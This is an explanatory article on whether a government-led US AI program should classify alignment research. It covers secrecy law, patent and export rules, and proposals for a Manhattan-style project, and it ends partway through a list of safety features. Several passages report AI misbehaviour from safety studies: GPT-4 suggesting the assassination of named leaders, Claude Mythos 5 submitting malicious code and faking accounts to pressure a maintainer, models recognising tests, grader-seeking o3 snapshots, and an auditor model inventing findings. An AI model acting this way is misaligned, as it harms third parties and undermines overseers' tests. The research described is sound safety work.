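# Proposals to classify alignment research inside national AI programs

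## Alignment research, national AI programs and government secrecy

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Companies, universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes publish much of it openly, as papers, code and reports. Some writers and officials want the United States to build the most capable AI in a government-led program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. Alignment research inside such a program might become secret too, either because someone decides it should or because it shares buildings and models with the work the government set out to hide.

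Alignment research is usually contrasted with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, but the two overlap. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out that a system that does what its developer intends is also more useful, and that the same technique often improves both safety and capability. Results that improve both are dual-use findings, and much of the argument for secrecy rests on them. Alignment may also serve a developer with bad intentions. If the developer is a government, a perfectly aligned system does what that government wants, even if its aims are bad. Guest and colleagues list this "bad principal problem" among the ways alignment work could backfire.

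### What alignment research produces

The most familiar result of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they preferred. OpenAI used it to make GPT-4 both a better product and a safer one. As Guest and colleagues recount, one round of training made the model as helpful as possible to users, and a later round made it less willing to do harm. Between the two rounds, a tester played a radical trying to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, whom it named.

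AI agents now help search for methods to mitigate alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. However, public benchmarks already measure these failures, so they are the easier part of the problem.

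Other researchers build tools for looking inside a model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't readily interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a way to turn activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

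Anthropic tested the tool on a small model that it had deliberately given a hidden motive. Auditors with the tool identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without it. Most attempts still failed, and the tool's descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The tool also revealed signs that Claude thought it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. Anthropic released the code and trained versions for several open models, so researchers elsewhere can check how well the tool works.

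Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether a model is trying to do what people want or trying to get a high score from the grader used in its training. The two are hard to tell apart because a good answer usually gets a good score. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore taught each model that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then measured which way its behavior shifted. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a training run that included no safety training. Later snapshots shifted more toward what they had been taught the grader rewarded. OpenAI does not release these snapshots, so nobody could have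 run the experiment without the company's cooperation.

Researchers also write up failures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests AI models and funds alignment research, discovered that some of its own tests had gone wrong. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

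The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in setups where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The institute and the company published separate analyses on the same day, October 23, so readers can compare them.

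Finally, there are safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on adapting it to frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, is a fair example. It examines eight ways the model might help bring about a catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data. It relies on four general claims, including that Anthropic's training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals and that a model with such goals very probably could not have hidden them from Anthropic's tests.

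METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk is "very low but not negligible", but METR was uncertain about the claim on hiding, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A model that never left a secret program would have no such record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic argument, about models automating research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

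### Who does the work, and how much comes out

The large AI companies do alignment research on their own models. Nonprofits and small specialist organizations such as METR and Apollo Research test those models or review the companies' claims. University groups publish many papers, usually without access to the newest systems. Governments also have their own institutes. Britain has UK AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.

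The output of alignment research is harder to count. The most thorough attempt is a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three big machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Their share of all papers rose from 0.3 percent to 8.3 percent. "Safety" here is somewhat wider than alignment and includes, for example, work on defending models against attack. Since 2019, Google DeepMind's staff have appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. But of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the project could retrieve, only 150 had a link to any safety organization, company or funder on its list. The rest presumably came mostly from universities.

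Those figures exclude preprints, reports and blog posts, through which most of the examples above reached the public. They include 657 papers since 2019 on the internal workings of models, but only 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a different sample, 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as safety or reliability work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a cruder count based on the companies' own websites, found safety's share of publications rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, though the fall may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about its products than it used to. None of these counts includes research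 that the companies don't publish.

Anyone, including rivals, can use alignment research that is published. Petri, for example, is an open-source tool in which one AI model questions another to find bad behavior. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used one of Petri's scores as a training reward and found that their auditing model learned to manufacture alarming findings. They switched to having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and a small model trained that way matched a much larger one at auditing. Their paper and code are also public, so other groups can build on the improved method.

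Alignment researchers also collaborate across companies. On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and six co-authors published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait, including a misaligned one, more common in a model. Four of the seven authors work at Apollo, one at OpenAI, one at its competitor Anthropic, and one at Redwood Research, another safety organization. If the work were classified, the government would have to approve each of them before they could discuss it together.

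### Three degrees of state involvement

When government involvement is lightest, private laboratories keep control of their own staff, models and plans, and the government is a customer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under this kind of arrangement, secrecy covers the contract work, and the company decides whether to publish the rest of its research.

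In a directed consortium, the companies remain separate businesses, but the government sets common goals, pools some of their people and computing power, and has a say in who sees the results. Sematech, which 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 with the Defense Department paying about half the cost, is a mild precedent, since the companies set much of its direction. A consortium could share alignment findings among competitors that now withhold them from each other, while still keeping them from everyone else.

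The far end of the range is a single state-run project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a case in which the US government brings the development of human-level AI under its direct control, without taking a position on whether that is likely or wise. This might not require nationalizing any company. The government could compel companies to accept contracts under the Defense Production Act, an American law on industrial supply for national defense, and could use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the Act could be applied this broadly in practice is contested. In such a project, the same government would employ the researchers, own the models and decide what was secret. From here on, "national AI program" means either this kind of project or a directed consortium.

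### Three kinds of secrecy

People call all sorts of things "secret", and for alignment research the differences matter a good deal.

Companies choose what to keep confidential. A company may withhold material because a competitor could profit from it or because publication might help an attacker, and it can later release the material or show it to an outsider on agreed terms. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its sabotage report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five, reported that they had little influence on its conclusions, and thought that some of one passage could have been public. The arrangement worked because Anthropic wanted a review. The same discretion can also keep safety work from being published at all. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* relays secondhand accounts of safety researchers at Google DeepMind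 finding it harder to get permission to publish.

Every government agency holds drafts, test results and company submissions that it has neither published nor classified. UK AISI could have kept its findings on Mythos 5 as this kind of record. Unlike classified records, these can be read without a security clearance, and the agency can often release them when it sees fit. Citizens in Britain and the United States can also request them under freedom-of-information law, although exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, block many requests.

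Classification is a government's formal decision to restrict information to people with clearance and a need to know. Disclosing it to anyone else can lead to prison. The company that paid for a classified result and the scientist who found it may not publish it until the government lifts the restriction. The classified testing of frontier models that the United States began in 2026 under Executive Order 14409 is an example.

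A clearance is a government's finding, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, ranked by how much damage disclosure would do. The process can take months, and the United States generally reserves clearances for its own citizens, which is a problem for a field that recruits worldwide. To see particular information, a cleared person also needs a "need to know", meaning that their present job requires it. Some programs also divide their work into compartments, which even cleared people can't access until an official admits them. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance who studies deception in AI models might therefore never learn that a team in the same building had caught a model deceiving its testers, if that result was in another compartment.

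### The question in dispute

Should a national AI program classify its alignment research?

Supporters of classification can argue that alignment methods make AI more useful as well as safer, so publishing them strengthens rival states, and that a precise account of a model's safeguards helps anyone trying to defeat them. A secure lead would also give the program time to make its own systems safe before a less careful competitor catches up. The program could still share selected findings with people working to reduce the risks, through national safety institutes, much as Guest and colleagues suggest for dual-use results.

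Opponents of classification can argue that uncontrolled AI is dangerous wherever it is built, as Hastings-Woodhouse does, so a country that withholds safety methods from its rivals endangers itself. Classification would also shut out the independent researchers most likely to notice mistakes in a program's safety case, and a program racing to finish first would have the strongest reasons to overlook those mistakes.

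## The legal routes to classifying alignment research

No American law lets the government classify alignment research as such. Officials' powers depend mostly on who did the work and who paid for it. They can make almost anything secret inside a state-run project, but they have few ways to stop a company from publishing research it did with its own money.

### Executive Order 13526

Ordinary classification is based on a president's order, which a later president can replace without asking Congress. The current order, Executive Order 13526, dates from December 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system.

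The text, which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces, allows classification only when four conditions hold:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision. That means the president, the vice president, an agency head, or someone to whom they have delegated the power in writing.
- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it.
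- The information falls into one of eight subject categories.
- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The ownership condition is the main protection for private research. If a company funds and conducts a study itself, the order doesn't apply, however dangerous the result.

The subject categories are much less restrictive. They include weapons, intelligence and cryptology, as well as "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to it. A way around a model's safeguards is a vulnerability, and many evaluation results describe capabilities.

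The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". The White House's 1982 order on classification has nearly the same wording. This limit would probably do little to protect alignment research in a national AI program, since such a program exists because AI matters to national security. Officials also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify information, they should leave it unclassified, but the order gives no one a right to enforce this rule on doubt in court.

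An agency can classify research without reviewing each document. It writes a classification guide that lists which facts are secret, and people who later use those facts copy the markings onto their own work. This is called derivative classification, and the people who do it don't need authority to classify. If a program's guide listed weaknesses in its main model as Secret, every researcher who wrote up a failure of that model would have to mark the report Secret, even if no official had ever considered whether alignment research should be secret. Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the collection reveals something new.

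The order binds agencies and the people they give access to. Criminal laws, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, set the penalties for leaks. A contractor or grant recipient who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The official who classifies the research sets a date or event that will end its classification. If the official can't pick an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Exemptions keep some records classified for longer. Ten years is a long time in this field, where the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback dates only from 2017. Research also remains classified if it leaks.

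People with access can challenge a classification, and members of the public can request a review. The last appeal short of the president goes to a panel of senior officials, which had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. According to ISOO, more than half reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline.

### Directive 189 and fundamental research

National Security Decision Directive 189 gives universities some further protection. President Reagan issued it in September 1985 after a long argument over how much the Soviet Union was gaining from open American science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

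Under National Security Decision Directive 189, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency should formally classify it, and should decide whether classification is needed before awarding the money. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the agency may not restrict research that it has left unclassified. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

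A university group's federally funded research on open models fits the definition well, but a company team's research on an unreleased model usually doesn't, because it is proprietary. The directive doesn't prevent a state project from classifying its research, since classification is the tool the directive prescribes. It is also only a presidential policy, so a president could withdraw it.

### Secrecy clauses in contracts

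A government contract can bring a company's research under Executive Order 13526, because the company is then producing information for the government. A classified contract includes a specification of which parts are classified and at what level. The company must accept security rules for its buildings, computers and staff, and these rules still apply after the contract ends if the information remains classified.

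Unclassified contracts can restrict publication too. A standard Defense Department clause forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause exempts information that is already public and results that the officer has accepted in writing as fundamental research. A company that breaks such a clause risks losing the contract or paying damages, but no one faces prison unless the company has also broken another law.

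Contract terms are often negotiable. OpenAI's 2025 defense contract, for instance, was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of deal largely exempt from ordinary procurement rules. The amount of AI work under contract may also grow. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that a presidential directive calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

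Anyone who receives a clearance also signs an agreement not to disclose secrets, and some agencies require staff to submit later writing for review. The Supreme Court has enforced these agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), it let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. A researcher who joined a secret program and later returned to a university could face similar limits for life.

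### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the ownership condition. Congress kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls after the war, as Quist (2002) recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 named the protected information Restricted Data. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. It does not cover information the government has declassified.

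Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the 1954 version of the Act treats such information as classified from the moment it exists, even if a student works it out independently. No official has to decide that a particular document is secret. Anyone who communicates the information with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used that way, can face fines and imprisonment. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law.

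The government has used this power on private work. Secrecy News reported that the government classified SILEX, a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium, and that an Energy Department official recalled at least one other case, also involving lasers. Restricted Data stays secret indefinitely unless the Energy Department removes it from the category, and the U.S. Code allows officials to put some information back.

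A little AI safety work may already fall under the Act. Evaluators sometimes test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. If it can, the test might produce Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson argue that this could happen even if the model pieced its answer together from public sources. Most alignment research has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the Act doesn't cover it.

### United States v. The Progressive

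In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to secrets, had written it after interviewing scientists and officials. The government accepted that much of the information was public, but argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before.

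Judge Robert Warren, of the federal district court in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction against publication. This was a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it takes place, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found this case different because Congress had passed a law aimed at this kind of information, and because he thought publication could cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

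The magazine appealed, but no higher court ruled on the question. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

One trial judge, relying on a specific statute, barred a private publisher from printing material about the hydrogen bomb for about six months. That is weak support for a ban on publishing AI research. Without a comparable AI statute, the government's position would look more like the one it lost in the Pentagon Papers case.

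### What Congress would have to pass

The fullest legal analysis of classifying AI research is in Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They consider classification a sound policy but conclude that no agency has the authority to impose it on private researchers. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political importance, and no existing law clearly grants this one. They think the Defense Production Act doesn't grant it either, because that law exists to secure supplies, not to restrict what people release.

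Congress would therefore have to name an agency and explicitly give it the power. To work as the Atomic Energy Act does, the law would also need a definition of the protected information, penalties, a way to seek injunctions and a procedure for declassification. Mark and Scher add that Congress should exempt the agency from the usual rulemaking process. White House review can take up to 90 days before a rule is proposed and another 90 before it becomes final, with a public comment period in between. The agency can also wait up to 208 days for permission to collect information from companies.

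The hardest part of writing an AI classification law might be defining what it covers. Nuclear law can be written around particular weapons and materials, but an AI law would have to deal with dual-use findings. If it covered any method that makes models more capable, it would include much of alignment research. Congress could exempt alignment research, but then somebody would have to decide which papers qualified.

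Even a well-drafted law would face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think the outcome may depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI meets this test. The government could make that argument more easily about research that makes dangerous systems possible, such as a precise recipe for removing a model's safeguards, than about research on detecting them, such as a paper on how to tell when a model is lying.

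Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because people don't use weights to exchange ideas. If they are right, a law could more easily restrict releasing the model used in an alignment experiment than publishing the paper about it. Courts have not settled these questions, and the group that hosts the analysis warns in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the topic is outside its expertise.

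### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only after someone applies for a patent. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defense agencies. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the USPTO notice *Secrecy and License To Export* (2026). The mildest type of order mainly controls exports. A stricter type requires the application to be handled like any other classified document, and a general order covers cases that fit neither.

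A patent secrecy order binds the applicant and anyone else who knows of the invention, as Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. Violating it can lead to a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. Inventors get little warning because the list of subjects that prompt a review is classified. The most recent public version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats.

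Each secrecy order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely. An inventor can ask for it to end, but the patent office forwards the request to a defense agency, which decides. After a refusal, the inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Inventors can also seek compensation, a right that a House committee in 1980 called "more illusory than real". One couple who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to court papers listed on FAS's *Invention Secrecy* page.

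At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in effect. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table the Federation of American Scientists compiles from patent office reports, shows 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the new orders were imposed on private inventors, compared with 25 in 2023. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, a video by a patent attorney, gives figures for fiscal 2025 of 6,543 orders in effect and 18 on private inventors, but gives no source for them. The federation's table sorts orders by agency, not subject, so it doesn't show how many concern AI.

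For alignment research this route is easy to avoid. Researchers mostly publish papers and code, and a company that files no patent application gives the patent office nothing to review. American law also lets inventors publish up to a year before applying, and a secrecy order can do little once a method is public. Nestor argues that this grace period has weakened the Act.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive technology. The State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. A company may need a license to send controlled technology abroad or to show it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). For example, an American company might need a license before showing a controlled method to a Chinese employee on a work visa. The restriction ends when the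 government grants a license or removes the technology from its list.

The Commerce Department's export controls generally do not cover published unclassified technology or the results of fundamental research intended for publication. They therefore affect unpublished work much more than papers. The department's AI restrictions have also focused on chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind it.

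The government has used export rules against published code before. In the 1990s, the State Department's rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license to share Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules prevented him from teaching the method or discussing it at conferences. A federal district court ruled that the code was speech, as Mark and Scher recount, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

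### One finding in three settings

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the model is deceiving someone. The table shows which American rules could restrict the finding.

| Route | The company's own work | Work under a government contract | Work inside a state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | No | Yes, if the company produced it for the government | Yes |
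| Restricted Data | Only if it includes nuclear weapons information | Same | Same |
| Patent secrecy order | Only after a patent application | Same | Same |
| Export controls | Possibly, before publication | Possibly, before publication | Possibly, but classification is stricter |
| Contract or staff agreement | Only the company's own rules | Yes, depending on the terms | Yes |

A company can usually publish research it did itself whenever it likes. Officials can ask it to wait, and a company that hopes for government business may well agree, but officials would struggle to force a delay. But if a paper draws on classified material, any part that reveals that material would be classified too. Such material could include results from the classified benchmarks for advanced models that *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) describes.

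Under a contract, what the government can classify depends largely on which work the contract covers. For example, a researcher might develop an alignment method on the company's budget and then test it on a defense system. The test results could be classified while the method stayed the company's own, but if the government had also paid for the method's development, it could try to classify the method too. A company that wants to keep publishing its alignment research would benefit from agreeing on the contract's scope before signing.

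In a state project, the finding would probably be secret as soon as the researcher wrote it down, because the classification guide would already cover the model. Under Executive Order 13526, an outside researcher who independently discovered the same pattern could still publish it, because the order protects only the government's own information. Restricted Data rules would bind the outsider as well. Even if the outsider published, the project's staff couldn't confirm the result or warn that the method had failed on a stronger model.

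### China and Britain

China's State Secrets Law bases classification on the harm that disclosure would do and has no equivalent of the American ownership condition. It defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests and that a legal procedure restricts to a limited group for a limited time. Science and technology is one of the listed fields. Government bodies and other authorized organizations decide what to classify, and the national or provincial secrecy authorities settle unclear or disputed cases. Secrecy normally lasts up to 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on the level.

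China's legislature revised the state secrets law in February 2024, effective May 1. The revision requires organizations to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still cause harm if leaked. It also calls for tighter control of data that becomes a state secret only when combined, and strengthens limits on people who leave secret work. A private Chinese company's method for detecting deception wouldn't automatically be secret, but officials who wanted to classify it wouldn't first have to show that the state had paid for it or owned it.

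Like American law, British law mainly covers people who work for the state. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to civil servants and government contractors who disclose information about fields such as defense, intelligence and international relations. For most of them, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. Outsiders can also commit an offense by passing on protected information that has leaked to them. The patent office can keep an application secret on grounds of national security or public safety, much as in the United States.

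The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authorization, even if the secret belongs to a private company. The maximum sentence is 14 years. UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 could cover a finding of theirs that touched on defense or intelligence. A researcher at a British university who made the same finding independently would ordinarily be free to publish it.

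## Who proposes a secret national program and what happens to alignment work in it

The American government would have the most control over alignment research in a program it ran itself, and several well-known proposals call for such a program or predict one. These proposals mostly discuss China, stolen models and AI that escapes human control. They give much less detail on who could read or publish an alignment paper, so readers have to infer this from the plans for buildings, staff and money.

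### The threats the proposals answer

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking information. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from that June, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that American AI companies guard their work so badly that China could steal it. He considers theft a safety problem as well as a military one, because a lead of a year or two would let the United States spend, say, six extra months on alignment before building superintelligence (AI far smarter than people), whereas he expects it would rush if it were only a month or two ahead.

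In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will be in charge by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. He expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, closer to a directed consortium than to a state laboratory. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option, because competing companies would be tempted to neglect safety and because he doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world.

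The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon asked for something similar. In November 2024 it urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. AGI is AI that can compete with people at every kind of mental work, and the threat here is that China gets it first. The commission's sentence mentions neither alignment nor secrecy, although invoking the Manhattan Project tends to suggest secrecy. Officials have kept using the comparison. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

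The most practical of the proposals is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI. The Harrises spent a year studying how a national project could work, interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers, and redacted parts of the published version. They worry about sabotage as well as theft, and report that one cheap attack could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months or more.

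Harris and Harris also take seriously the possibility that nobody can control a superintelligence. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of one at between 10 and 80 percent, though this range comes from conversations with only 12 current or former employees of AI companies. Harris and Harris want a long American lead partly to allow time to work on this problem, and they want the government to disrupt Chinese AI projects to secure that lead.

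*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the Army the role of bringing science and defense together, citing the secret cities it built and guarded in the 1940s. Some researchers who want an international halt to frontier AI describe a US national project as one of four possible futures, though not the one they favor.

Hastings-Woodhouse worries that if the government takes over AI development, a careless project could damage national security more than leaving AI to the companies would. Such a project might build something it can't control, or take needless risks because it has misjudged how close its rivals are.

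### Which work would become secret

Aschenbrenner explicitly calls for secrecy around model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs that make better models possible. He estimates that the algorithmic secrets alone could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. Researchers would work in facilities built for classified material, undergo intense vetting and share details only with colleagues who needed them. Perhaps a few dozen people would know exactly how a given breakthrough worked.

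Alignment methods aren't on his list of things to protect, and much of the alignment research he praises is public. He helped run an OpenAI experiment that used a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The stronger model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its own full ability. The essay also discusses published attempts to build a lie detector for AI from a model's internal activity.

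But Aschenbrenner's category of algorithmic secrets would probably still include much alignment research. He credits safety researchers with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he calls the biggest breakthrough in making AI commercially useful. He describes the goal of current alignment research as finding a successor to RLHF that works on systems smarter than people. If researchers found one that made models more useful by as much as RLHF did, it would be the kind of breakthrough he wants to keep secret.

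In Aschenbrenner's favorite historical example, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish a measurement suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got his own graphite measurement wrong, and by Aschenbrenner's account the German project, with no correct figure to compare, wasted its effort on heavy water instead. Secrecy worked because the uncorrected mistake kept Germany from building a bomb. But a mistake in alignment might have the opposite effect, because a rival who wrongly believed that its AI was safe would go ahead and build it.

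Harris and Harris would move research, including the development of algorithms, to new sites far from cities and vet everyone who worked there. Alignment research would become secret because it happened at these sites, but they don't ask for a ban on publishing it either. A senior researcher at one leading company told them that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, so vetting could exclude many alignment specialists. Harris and Harris suggest finding faster ways to clear foreign researchers.

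They also argue that control and security are sometimes the same problem. A spy with access to a project's training data might plant a hidden weakness in the model, so that an apparently obedient system would serve another country. Officials who accepted this argument would have a reason to restrict reports on how the project checks its models, since those reports might help a spy avoid the checks.

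Harris and Harris expect private investors to keep paying for more capable AI in return for a share of the profits. They want the government to pay for security, oversight and much of the research on control, because they think investors have little reason to. The power to classify research depends heavily on who paid for it, so this split could give the government a clearer right to classify the alignment research than the capabilities research. A contract covering the whole project would remove that difference, but a loose partnership might not.

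Even if officials classified very little, secure buildings would change how people do alignment research. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes facilities with armed guards, no phones and computers cut off from outside networks, where few people can enter more than one working area. A report by RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government, treats compartmentalization as a core principle for protecting algorithmic insights and says stronger protection brings organizational trade-offs.

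Those trade-offs could be especially harmful to alignment researchers. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the field has few general theories, so researchers mostly learn by experimenting on the most capable model they can get. Strong security lets fewer people use that model and makes them wait for permission to run an experiment or use a new tool.

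Aschenbrenner thinks such delays are worth it. He would rather have American research go at 90 percent of its normal speed and stay secret than go at full speed and leak. That's a reasonable trade if the aim is to stay ahead. But he also wants the lead in order to make AI safe, so it matters which research slows down. If security delays alignment research more than capabilities research, some of the time gained by secrecy is lost.

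### Who would hear the bad news

Aschenbrenner expects a project to face ambiguous signs of danger while under pressure to hurry, as do Harris and Harris. He imagines leaders who have seen some worrying test results and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen their model. He proposes a serious chain of command, though he isn't confident that a government project would handle such decisions well.

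Harris and Harris report that some AI companies use their policy staff to filter what the government hears, and they want project leaders and overseers to talk directly to the researchers. They also want legal protection for researchers who contradict their managers, a duty to report problems, and a large share of computing power for work on control. One former intelligence executive suggested an ombudsman for AI control, and Harris and Harris would give at least one full-time expert some authority over the whole project. These measures would help information reach the project's leaders, but they give researchers elsewhere no way to examine the same evidence.

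Hastings-Woodhouse has thought hardest about these internal checks. The recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or which recommendations they supported, so the recommendations are better read as one author's informed design than as a survey of expert opinion.

The paper announces four priorities but describes only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is. It should stay willing to abandon the race if it can't build AGI safely. And its leaders should plan from the beginning for what they would do after succeeding. Seven safety features are supposed to make this possible:

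- Technical teams report to project leaders at regular intervals, whenever training reaches a new scale, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Staff can also raise objections anonymously through a representative.
- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, with more senior approval needed to extend the halt. Before major steps, such as putting a new model to work inside the project, a team has to present a safety case.
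- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether each safety case is good enough. A supermajority has to approve before the work continues.
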